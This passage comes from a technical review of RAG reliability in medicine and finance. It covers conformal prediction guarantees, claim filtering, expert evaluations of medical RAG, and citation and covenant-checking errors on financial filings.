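The operator computes the score of the correct answer in each of $n$ calibration cases and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

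where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the set contains the first two. If it gives them 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the set contains only the first.

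The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. Add the new question's correct answer to the 99 calibration cases, and there are 100 scores. If the new case is the same kind of case as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has one of the lowest 90 ranks with probability 90%, and in exactly those cases the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only raise this probability. In general,

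$$P\bigl(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Coverage here means the probability that the set contains the correct answer, not the share of questions answered. *CAS* (2026), which applies the method to systems that search repeatedly, states the guarantee for cases drawn independently from the same distribution. The guarantee also holds under a weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The model doesn't need to be accurate or well calibrated, but a poor model will produce large sets.

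The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples and new questions, not the probability that the set for a particular patient is right. Actual coverage varies from one calibration sample to another. With 99 cases, the long-run coverage is usually within about 3 percentage points of 90%, but an unlucky sample could leave it near 84%.

### Sets of answers and sets of passages

*URAG* uses conformal prediction to compare RAG methods on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with a 10% error target. Its health questions come from HealthVer, where the model must decide whether the evidence supports a medical claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The benchmark used 665 cases for calibration and 667 for testing. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary retrieval raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average size of the prediction set hardly changed, from 2.62 to 2.65 of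 the three options.

A set that size is almost useless, since sets chosen at random would need an average of 2.7 options to contain the right one 90% of the time. The benchmark describes large sets as appropriate caution and recommends ordinary retrieval for healthcare partly for that reason. The sets would be more helpful if their size varied with the risk of error, but it barely did. Ordinary retrieval got 88% of answers right on the claims that the model had judged correctly without documents and 27% on the rest, yet the sets averaged 2.59 and 2.69 options. A larger model might produce more useful sets.

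In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) use the same method to select two sets of passages for each claim, one that supports it and one that refutes it. A classifier estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim, and calibration on labelled claims sets a separate threshold for each side. With a 10% error target, the support set has at least a 90% probability of containing a truly supporting passage, provided the search found one. The refutation set has an equivalent guarantee.

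One example claim was that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gave 40,625 and another gave 40,627, and the method classed the first as supporting the claim and the second as contradicting it. This would help an analyst whose index holds both the original and the amended loan agreement. On a benchmark of such claims, the support sets met the guarantee 92.1% of the time. They held 3.26 passages on average, fewer than half of which supported the claim, so the user still has to read them.

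The guarantee covers only which passages appear in the sets, not whether the system's verdict on the claim is correct. With a weaker classifier, the support sets still met the guarantee 87.7% of the time, but the accuracy of the verdicts fell from 90% to 52%. In a small trial with live retrieval, the retrieved passages contained no relevant evidence for 142 claims. The system should have abstained on all of these claims but did not abstain on any.

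### Removing doubtful claims

For longer answers, conformal methods delete claims until the rest are likely to be sound. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the idea to work by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024 and its use in RAG to Feng and colleagues' Conformal-RAG in 2025. The system splits an answer into claims and scores each claim $c$ against the retrieved documents $D$:

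$$R(c) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \max_{d \in D}\ \text{sim}(x, d)\,\text{sim}(c, d)\Bigr)$$

A claim scores highly if some document is similar to both the question $x$ and the claim. In each calibration answer, a judge marks the unsupported claims, and the operator records the highest score among them. The operator sorts these recorded scores and, as before, uses the value in position $k$ as the threshold. The system keeps only the claims that score above the threshold. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, every claim it keeps is supported.

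Similarity is a poor test of whether a source supports a claim. "The ceiling in December is 5.25" and "The ceiling in December is 5.00" would be almost equally similar to the covenant clause. Any threshold high enough to remove the wrong figure would probably remove the right one too.

Rehman and Yeh tested two models in systems that search in several steps, using three sets of general-knowledge questions. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had support for every claim. With a 95% target, the share rose to 96% to 97%. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and 49% to 90% of the answers lost all their claims.

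An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a later study, reports the non-empty answers separately. In this study, the model determined when to search again, and the target was also 95%.

| Model | Question set | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with full support |
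|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers met the standard, but 83% of all its answers met it because they were empty. Among the non-empty answers, 89% had full support, below the 95% target. This does not violate the guarantee, which applies to all answers together, including the empty ones.

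The experiments used only 30 calibration questions at a time. With a 95% target, $k$ is then 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the calibration sample, and one unusual claim can determine it. Each model also judged the support for its own claims.

Even when the filter keeps some claims, they may be too few to act on. A filtered answer about metformin might contain only the statement that it treats type 2 diabetes. It would be more dangerous if the filter kept "doctors should not start metformin at an eGFR between 30 and 45" but deleted the advice for patients who already take it. Every remaining claim would be true, but a doctor could wrongly take a patient off the drug.

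### Patient subgroups and market shifts

*Filtering with Confidence* (2025) notes that a guarantee of average coverage does not rule out large differences between kinds of case. Suppose 80% of a hospital's questions are about patients with ordinary kidney function, and the sets contain the right answer for 95% of them. The other 20% are about patients with kidney disease, and the sets contain the right answer for only 70% of those. Overall coverage is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds, but the error rate is six times higher for the patients with kidney disease, who are most at risk from metformin.

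As with recalibration, the hospital can treat each group separately, but each group needs its own checked cases. With a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine cases before the method can exclude any answer, and many more for a stable threshold. Jenkins and Cardei tried separate thresholds on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. Support coverage was 83.3% against a 90% target, apparently because the calibration and test claims came from different pages. Grouping the claims by the first letter of the page title raised coverage to 86.9%. They chose this fix after seeing the problem, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a planned test would give.

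A change in the market can break the guarantee for every group. Suppose a bank calibrates its system in a calm year, when few borrowers are near their debt limits. After interest rates rise, more questions involve near-breaches, waivers and amended terms, which are harder to answer. New scores then tend to be higher than the calibration scores, so a new score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among them. The true error rate could be far above 10%, and the calculation would not show the increase.

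Changes inside the system can have the same effect. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a claim filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers with only true claims sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. The share also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

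*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to select passages likely to come from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but the statistical guarantee did not hold in general because exchangeability depended on how the retriever was set up. An operator that changes its model, search settings or document collection should therefore treat the old threshold as unproven.

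### Answers with conditions

Medical evidence often supports a claim only under certain conditions, and a system that can only keep or delete claims cannot express those conditions. In *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Kan (2026) gives the system four possible actions: answer in full, answer in part or with conditions, report a conflict, or abstain. The system uses templates to turn the question into claims, then checks the evidence for certain words that signal support, contradiction or a limitation. It chooses an action using fixed rules that depend on the type of question. Questions about pregnancy, for example, tend to get conditional answers. Each claim the system states has a certificate, which records the evidence for the claim but does not provide a statistical guarantee.

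The table gives the results on 319 test questions from public medical sources. A critical claim counts as unsupported if the system states it but the dataset's labels do not mark it as usable.

| Method | Critical claims without support | Usable claims kept | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alone | 8.8% | 100% | 59% |
| The same thresholds for all questions | 0% | 97% | 55% |
| Full system | 0% | 99.7% | 90% |
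| Most common action for the source and question type | – | – | 93% |

The last method does not read the evidence, yet it chooses the correct action more often than the full system. Much of the 90% could therefore come from regularities in the dataset. Kan reports this and argues that the full system is valuable because it links claims to evidence, which the simpler method cannot do. On 78 test questions whose sources and evidence were absent from the training data, the full system's accuracy fell to 77%, mostly because of questions based on research abstracts.

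None of the 319 questions called for abstention. Kan tested abstention by removing all the evidence, and the full system then abstained every time, as did the version with the same thresholds for all questions. The test did not include the harder task of recognising that a set of relevant passages lacks the answer.

The zero rate of unsupported critical claims also depends on weak labels, which Kan derived from how the dataset was built, not from clinicians' judgments. A review of 100 items against official sources agreed with the weak labels in 73 cases (kappa 0.50). Of the 27 disagreements, 22 were over whether the evidence supported a claim fully or only under conditions. That distinction matters in deciding whether a patient with an eGFR of 40 can stay on metformin. Kan describes the results as evidence about the labelling protocol, not validation of clinical safety, which would need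 independent data, expert judgment and questions that naturally call for abstention.

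## Evidence from clinical decision support

Clinicians already use retrieval-augmented tools to answer questions about patients. The makers of two such tools, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, advertise links to sources, stated assumptions and ratings of the evidence rather than a probability that the answer is right.

### What deployed tools show

UpToDate is a clinical reference work with recommendations from more than 7,600 clinicians. Its AI version answers only from this content, according to *UpToDate Expert AI*, a product page by the publisher, Wolters Kluwer. Links in the answer connect statements to UpToDate topics, and a side panel shows the supporting text. The recommendations use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. The publisher's list of features does not include a confidence score.

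Each answer comes with its assumptions. Chief Healthcare Executive (2025) gives the example of an answer that assumes the patient is an adult who is not in hospital, since a child would probably need a smaller dose. For the patient with an eGFR of 40, a line such as "assumes the patient is not yet taking metformin" would show the doctor which rule the answer used. A low confidence score might indicate a problem with the answer but wouldn't identify it.

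Wolters Kluwer also offers one-click access to the step-by-step rationale "used to generate" each answer. If a language model writes that rationale, it can be doubted for the same reason as a citation.

OpenEvidence highlights references that are highly relevant, come from top journals or report new research. In July 2026, it added EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the published evidence behind every answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). The trade publication HIT Consultant reports that EvidenceGrade adapts GRADE and also covers questions without an official guideline. It is meant to give small observational studies less weight than randomised, blinded trials.

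A weak study can fully support a claim, and support checks don't measure study quality. Evidence grades do, but they don't show whether the answer uses the study correctly. In the deceptive grounding cases described earlier, where a model presents one drug's trial as evidence about another, the trial could deserve the highest grade. OpenEvidence also describes the graded evidence as "used to inform" the answer, but grading the studies cannot establish that claim about citation faithfulness.

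There is little independent evidence on these products. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references in OpenEvidence's answers but found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes an evaluation in which general-purpose frontier models outperformed clinical AI tools on all three tests. On one test, the clinical tools did about as well as Google's AI Overview. The same page quotes a medical librarian who cannot assess OpenEvidence's sources or searches because access requires a clinician's identification number. A tool with slightly worse answers might still be the better choice if its sources were easier to check, so a ranking of answers alone is not enough to choose between tools.

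### What health-care studies test

Research on medical RAG mostly measures final answers. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 health-care studies published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation of any kind | 94 | 59.9% |
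| A separate test of retrieval | 47 | 29.9% |
| A formal safety evaluation | 45 | 28.7% |
| Groundedness or faithfulness | 41 | 26.1% |
| Fine-grained checks of evidence, such as claim by claim | 22 | 14.0% |
| A test in or close to real clinical work | 17 | 10.8% |

If a study tests only the final answer, a hospital cannot tell whether an error came from the search, the model's reading of the passages or what the model learned in training. Quality controls were uncommon. Only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluation reported how well the raters agreed, and only 15 of the 41 that used a language model as a judge took steps to control its biases.

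The shares could be even lower across all medical RAG research, because Zhao and colleagues used search terms such as "grounding" and "hallucination" to find studies that evaluate their systems. The review also counts every study that reported a test, whether or not the system passed it.

### An expert evaluation of each stage

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim and colleagues had eighteen medical experts separately judge the search, the model's choice of evidence and the final answer, for a total of 80,502 annotations. The study used 100 questions from real patients and 100 detailed cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question with and without sixteen passages retrieved from research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a medical reference collection.

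Each question had a list of essential statements that a correct answer should contain, and a passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of them, even partly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage at all. Together, the sixteen passages supported a third of the essential statements. For the exam-style cases, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the dense detail in the cases, such as medical histories and lists of symptoms. A doctor's question about a particular patient would often contain the same kind of detail.

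The models then made poor use of what the search had found.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
| Answers free of factual errors, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Change with retrieval | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Change in the share of true statements | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
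| Change in the share of essential statements covered | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

A drop of six percentage points is twelve answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on which statements were true (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement). So the results are better evidence that ordinary retrieval failed to improve the answers than that it reliably makes them worse.

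The first row also differs from citation precision as defined earlier, because a passage that supports none of the essential statements may still support the minor claim it is cited for.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether statements were more often true when they cited relevant passages. GPT-4o's statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant one. For Llama, the figures were 93.8% and 85.5%. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4o had learned most of these facts in training, so its answers depended less on the passages. An irrelevant citation is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's claim is false, though it is somewhat better evidence for a weak model.

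In total, 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's did not match any retrieved passage. The researchers could not find 13% of GPT-4o's unmatched references online and 77% of Llama's, or about 1% of all GPT-4o's references and 29% of Llama's.

When the search found a passage supporting an essential statement and the model cited that passage, coverage of such statements rose with retrieval from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. Part of this gain is circular, because a model that cites a passage for a statement has usually included the statement. When no passage supported the statement, coverage fell by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama.

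Kim and colleagues improved the results with two changes. They trained a filter on the experts' labels to discard irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first answer as a new search query. With both changes, Llama scored up to 12.0 and 8.2 percentage points higher on two difficult sets of exam questions than it did without retrieval, and GPT-4o scored up to 3.4 and 6.6 points higher. These figures are the best from six settings for the number of passages, so they slightly overstate the benefit. GPT-4o did not improve on three other sets, where it already answered 86% to 93% of the questions correctly.

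If the model's first answer is wrong, using it to search again may retrieve passages that agree with it. This would build post-rationalization into the system, which is a drawback for anyone who relies on the citations.

### When the collection contains the answer

A German benchmark had much better results. For *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions from the national guideline on oral cavity cancer. Five models answered them with and without passages from that guideline, so each model served as its own control.

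The search had 92% recall among its top five passages. An automated judge flagged hallucinated content in 4% of answers, down from 42%, and rated accuracy 0.64 points higher on a five-point scale. Hallucinations fell for every model, but the accuracy gain came mostly from the weaker models and was small or not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5. Citation groundedness, which the researchers computed from the retrieval logs, rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. The baseline was necessarily 0% because a model without the guideline has no retrieved passage to cite.

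Kim and colleagues' results probably differ mainly because their questions matched their documents less closely. Vollmer and colleagues searched one guideline that contained every answer, whereas Kim and colleagues searched a vast general collection using questions that were not written from it. The German questions also favoured retrieval because 17 of the 50 were about how strongly the guideline recommends something or how it grades the evidence, details that a model without the guideline has to recall from training. The German benchmark is closer to a hospital loading its own protocols and getting questions about them, while Kim and colleagues' test is closer to a tool that searches the medical literature for any question.

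The benchmark's expert ratings may have been biased, because the raters could tell which answers came from a model with the guideline. When the researchers removed the citations from all the answers and asked three surgeons to guess which were which, the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. One system's average rating also rose from 3.80 to 4.78 between two rounds of scoring, and Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the raters expected retrieval to help. The researchers therefore rely more on the retrieval logs and the automated judge. But the judge may also have distinguished the two kinds of answer, and the researchers accept that its agreement with the surgeons does not rule out a shared bias. The logs avoid this problem but measure only retrieval and citation. A bias in favour of retrieval is unlikely to explain Kim and colleagues' results, which were unfavourable to retrieval.

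An unequal comparison can exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, found that retrieval raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 68% to 91.3% on 150 questions. Fifty of those questions tested whether the model would escalate an emergency or decline an off-topic question, but the version without retrieval had no instructions to do either. On the clinical questions, only a version with both retrieval and fine-tuning did significantly better than the plain model.

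### Overconfidence in an immunology test

*Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support* (Arzehgar, Varasteh Yazdi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on sorting 169 patients with inherited immune disorders into ten disease classes. Genetic tests had confirmed each patient's class. The models received either a short record with the patient's age, family history and first symptoms, or a full record that added laboratory results.

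Retrieval from a textbook and an expert classification raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score from 43% to 67% on the full records. DeepSeek-R1 with retrieval also reached 67% on the short records, but its results without retrieval varied too much for the gain to be statistically significant.

Two of the four prompts allowed the models to reply "I don't know". Across four models, 169 patients, two versions of each record and three runs, the models had about 8,000 chances to abstain. Only DeepSeek-R1 did so, three times, although no model had an average F1 above 43% without retrieval. Arzehgar and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident.

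That conclusion rests on how rarely the models abstained. The researchers also tested whether a model's stated confidence separated patients in each disease class from the others, and averaged the results over the classes. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.51 to 0.64 without retrieval and 0.60 to 0.74 with the best retrieval method. Retrieval made the confidence scores more informative, but still not good enough to use for deciding which patients need a specialist's review. The researchers did not compare stated confidence with accuracy, so the study does not report calibration error.

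The models' consistency did not indicate accuracy either. Gemini's answers on the full records barely changed across three runs (a kappa of 0.98), but its F1 was only 43%. The answers were consistent partly because the researchers had set the models to vary their output very little.

### When the model follows false evidence

The stage-by-stage evaluation treats failure to use a relevant passage as an error, but using a passage is only desirable if the passage is right. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the passage is badly wrong.

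One study used 203 questions from systematic reviews, each asking how a treatment compared with an alternative, and the reports of the clinical trials that answered them. It replaced the treatment's name throughout each question and its reports with a made-up word, an unrelated real medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas or heroin. Nine models had to classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or choose "uncertain".

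Without the trial reports, the models chose "uncertain" more often, which suggests that they sometimes recognised an implausible treatment. When given the reports, they mostly chose the answer the original trials supported, regardless of the treatment's new name. The reports also concentrated nearly all the probability on one answer before the model began writing, so a confidence score based on those probabilities would have been high.

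Asking the models to be sceptical helped only a little. With such a prompt, no model answered "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often for the false treatments than for the real ones. Telling the model to act as an experienced clinician made no difference, and neither larger models nor one trained on medical text did noticeably better. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned the problem. One response questioned a trial because cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment, but another reinterpreted a SIM card as "possibly absorbable" material.

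An answer that credits heroin with a health benefit could be grounded, correctly cited and faithful to its source, in the senses used earlier. A system passes the hospital's test if it follows its source in the same way when the metformin threshold is changed from 30 to 35. That system will also follow a mistake in the label, so the hospital has to control what enters the collection.

The questions were about what the supplied studies found, so a model that reported the findings was arguably following its instructions. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow their context, and do not prescribe where to draw the line. But a model can report a finding and also flag it as implausible, as a doctor would expect. A real collection is more likely to contain a retracted trial or a dose corrupted by file conversion than a trial of bowling balls, and a model that accepts a bowling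 ball as a treatment will probably not flag a misplaced decimal point. The newest models tested were small versions from 2025, such as GPT-5-mini, and current frontier models may flag such errors more often.

### Guidelines that explain another model's score

In the systems described so far, the same model produces the answer and explains it. Some clinical systems instead use a conventional classifier to compute a risk score from the patient's measurements, and a language model then explains the score using retrieved guidelines.

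Tokatlı (2026), in *HepDecide*, describes a prototype of this kind for chronic liver disease. It is meant to help doctors who are not liver specialists decide whom to refer. The system works in four steps:

1. A classifier uses age, sex, blood tests and similar data to estimate a risk, such as the probability of cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver).
2. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, divides the classifier's output among the patient's measurements.
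3. A search finds the two guideline passages that best match the query.
4. A language model receives the risk, the five most influential measurements, the patient's results and the two passages, and writes a report.

SHAP expresses the classifier's output $\hat{y}$ as a sum,

$$\hat{y} = \varphi_0 + \sum_i \varphi_i$$

where $\varphi_0$ is a baseline and $\varphi_i$ is the contribution of measurement $i$. These contributions describe how the classifier behaved, as context attribution does for passages.

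The guideline passages do not affect the risk score, because the classifier calculates it before the search begins. A citation in the report can support advice about what to do at a given level of risk, but it cannot show why this patient's risk was 78%.

The report can also differ from the classifier's reasoning in other ways. The language model receives SHAP values for only the five most influential measurements, though it also sees the patient's other results. In Tokatlı's re-analysis, these five account for 58% to 73% of the total attribution, depending on the condition. The SHAP values in that re-analysis describe the classifier before calibration, while the final probability comes from a calibrated combination of several classifiers. The language model can also add medical reasoning that the classifier never used. In one example, SHAP attributes a 50-year-old woman's high cirrhosis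 score mainly to her low platelet count. A doctor would correctly connect that to raised pressure in the vein that feeds the liver, but the classifier has learned only that low platelet counts and cirrhosis tend to occur together.

A report with accurate citations can still explain a score incorrectly. HepDecide's liver cancer score comes from a classifier that learned to predict one-year survival from data on patients who already had the disease. Tokatlı warns that the score is not the probability of having cancer. If a language model presented it as that probability, it could mislead the doctor even while citing a screening guideline accurately.

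A good explanation doesn't make the score accurate either. On 121 test patients, the cirrhosis classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for FIB-4, a simple index that doctors already use. Only five of those patients had cirrhosis, too few to establish which is better. Tokatlı reports no results for the written explanations because the records of their evaluation no longer exist.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Pisa prototype that combines the two kinds of explanation. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) predicts diabetes. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one patient, lists the measurements that influenced the prediction. A RAG system makes its own prediction from the same patient data and explains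 it. If the two predictions agree, the doctor sees the RAG system's explanation.

That explanation describes a different model's reasons for reaching the same conclusion. In the published example, LIME gives the most weight to the patient's glucose level, followed by body mass index and age. The RAG system bases its conclusion on glucose alone, and its output includes a statement that its documents contain no specific criteria for diagnosing diabetes. One of the four documents it lists as relevant is an article about the mean. Mannocci and colleagues call the explanation consistent with LIME's, but the two agree only on the most important measurement.

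Agreement between the two models is also a weak sign that they are right. The random forest was right for 75% of patients and the RAG system for 71%, and they agreed on 82%. Both were therefore right for about 64% of patients and both wrong for about 18%. When they agreed, the prediction was right about 78% of the time, only slightly more often than the random forest alone. More than one in five of the explanations shown would therefore support a wrong prediction.

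A separate classifier is worth keeping because the random forest was more accurate than the RAG system and developers can calibrate it on patient data. The risk is presenting the language model's text as the classifier's reasoning. In *Aegis*, Han, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a lung cancer screening prototype that keeps classification separate from the language model's text. Fixed rules assign the risk category and record the factors behind it, while a separate assistant answers general health questions from retrieved pages. They have not tested the quality of the assistant's retrieval or citations.

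A developer who wants a language model to explain a classifier's score could test it by changing only the list of influential measurements. If the developer replaces platelet count with age and the report still attributes the score to platelet count, the language model is relying on its general medical knowledge instead of the classifier's attributions.

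## Evidence from financial risk assessment

Financial risk analysts use language models to answer questions from company filings, draft credit memos (the written case for or against a loan), check covenants and summarise exposures (everything a borrower and its affiliates owe the bank). In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) sorts similar work in investment banking into extraction, retrieval, synthesis, comparison and drafting, and argues that an expert should be able to verify the output in minutes. The paper uses other language models to score the models it compares, so its criteria are more useful than its rankings.

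Omissions are harder to find than wrong figures. An analyst can catch a wrong figure by checking it against the filing. If an exposure summary leaves out one credit line, the figures for the other lines may all be correct and correctly cited, but the total will be too low.

### What a citation to a figure has to identify

Suppose a loan agreement limits a borrower's net leverage to 3.25. The borrower has $840 million of debt, $120 million of cash and EBITDA of $240 million for the past twelve months. Its EBITDA a year earlier was $210 million.

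$$\frac{840 - 120}{240} = 3.0 \qquad\qquad \frac{840 - 120}{210} \approx 3.43$$

The borrower is within its limit, but a system that used last year's EBITDA would report a breach. If EBITDA had fallen from 240 to 210 instead, the same mistake would cause the system to miss a real breach.

Both EBITDA figures come from real filings, so a citation to either leads to a document that contains the number. The claim "EBITDA was 210" would pass a support check against last year's filing, much as one drug's trial result passes in an answer about another drug (deceptive grounding). Only checking the period reveals the error, and this is much easier if the claim states its period. For example, last year's filing does not support the claim "EBITDA for the twelve months to September 2026 was 210".

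A page number isn't precise enough either. Annual reports usually print two years' figures in adjacent columns, so 240 and 210 may be in the same table row. To explain the ratio, the system has to identify the cell, period and unit of each input and show the calculation.

| Item | Value | Source | Date or period | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 840 | Balance sheet, total debt, current-year column | At 30 September 2026 | $ million |
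| Cash | 120 | Balance sheet, cash, current-year column | At 30 September 2026 | $ million |
| EBITDA | 240 | Earnings table, EBITDA, current-year column | Twelve months to 30 September 2026 | $ million |
| Limit | 3.25 | Covenant clause | Test on 30 September 2026 | Ratio |
| Net leverage | 3.0 | Calculation: (840 − 120) ÷ 240 | Test on 30 September 2026 | Ratio |

The last row may not match anything in the documents, because the borrower may not publish the ratio. Citations can support its inputs, but the analyst also has to check the formula and the units. A system that combines debt in thousands with EBITDA in millions will be wrong by a factor of a thousand. *FinSAgent* (2026), which presents a question-answering system for US filings, treats unit and scale errors as a separate category.

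Existing tests often check citations only to the level of the table. *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark for citing evidence in documents, tells models to cite a whole table rather than a single row, and *DocAttriBench* (2026) also treats the whole table as the evidence. A model could therefore take a figure from the wrong column and still get full marks for citing the right table. *LingDT-VL-OCR* (2026) notes that auditing and compliance often need references to single cells, which most table-reading models do not reliably provide. It adds a component that predicts each cell's position on the page.

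Software can also search the page for the value the model extracted. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) treats a value that appears nowhere on the page as a strong sign of error, and a value that appears more than once as ambiguous. This check would catch an invented EBITDA figure, but it could miss the error in the leverage example, because 210 might appear exactly once, in last year's column.

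### Retrieval errors and reasoning errors

FinanceBench (2023) was an early test on real filings, with 10,000 question-answer pairs. According to *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding*, models gave a wrong answer or refused to answer on most questions, even with access to the filings.

*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates search errors from reasoning errors by testing models once with the right passages and once with the passages a search returned. Its 7,500 questions cover 2,472 filings by 43 companies. The table gives GPT-5's results, using the best of five search methods for each task.

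| Task | Human experts | GPT-5 with the right passages | GPT-5 with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details within one filing | 92% | 43% | 26% |
| Comparing companies | 83% | 44% | 11% |
| Following one company over several years | 86% | 44% | 19% |

The last two columns are not perfectly comparable because GPT-5 also had web search when it received the right passages, and the retrieval test used only 500 questions per task. The gap is still large, and it also appears in other models. Qwen3-235B fell from 40% to 24% on single filings and from 20% to 6% on questions about several years.

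For 58% of the questions about several companies, the search missed evidence on at least one company. Better reasoning would not fix this, because a model cannot compare two borrowers' debts using a passage about only one. Keyword search found evidence from the correct period in 94% of cases, compared with 75% for a dense search using a finance-specific model, but dense search was better at finding evidence on several companies. Searching one borrower's file would be easier for a bank than searching across 43 companies, but the search would still need to match the period.

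Models scored low even with the right passages partly because the marking was strict. GPT-5 gave partly correct answers to 41% of the questions about single filings, and these counted as failures. Only 15% of its answers contained errors or contradictions. Some of the clear errors involved time periods. In one answer about revenue by region, a model found the right two percentages, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years.

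Running code for calculations can remove many arithmetic errors. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) compares a basic RAG system with one that has a retriever trained for finance and writes and runs a program for each calculation. On FinQA, a set of questions that require arithmetic on figures from company reports, the basic system made 208 arithmetic errors and the second system made 25. Errors on questions that needed several tables or documents barely changed, from 76 to 77. Most of the second system's remaining errors were on these questions or came from extracting the wrong data.

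Asking a model why it failed does not reliably show whether the evidence was missing or the reasoning was wrong. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, asked models to diagnose FinQA answers for which the researchers already knew the type of error. Three models without special training were right only 43% to 55% of the time. Asking the same model to act as a reviewer instead of the answer's author changed its diagnosis in 18% to 53% of cases. An operator can get a better diagnosis by marking the passages that each test question needs and checking whether the search returned them.

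### Checking covenants with formulas

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, tested models on 143 covenants from real US loan agreements, using figures they constructed to put each borrower close to or far from its limit. The models had to determine whether the borrower complied, how far its earnings could fall before a breach, and how much more it could borrow. In the leverage example, EBITDA could fall by 7.7%, to about 221.5, and debt could rise by 60.

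Models that read the loan clause and answered directly were least accurate where mistakes matter most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall 20% before a breach, but only 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% past its limit. It reported 83% of these breaches, but gave the correct shortfall in earnings for only 28%. An analyst needs the shortfall to judge whether a breach is minor or a sign of serious trouble.

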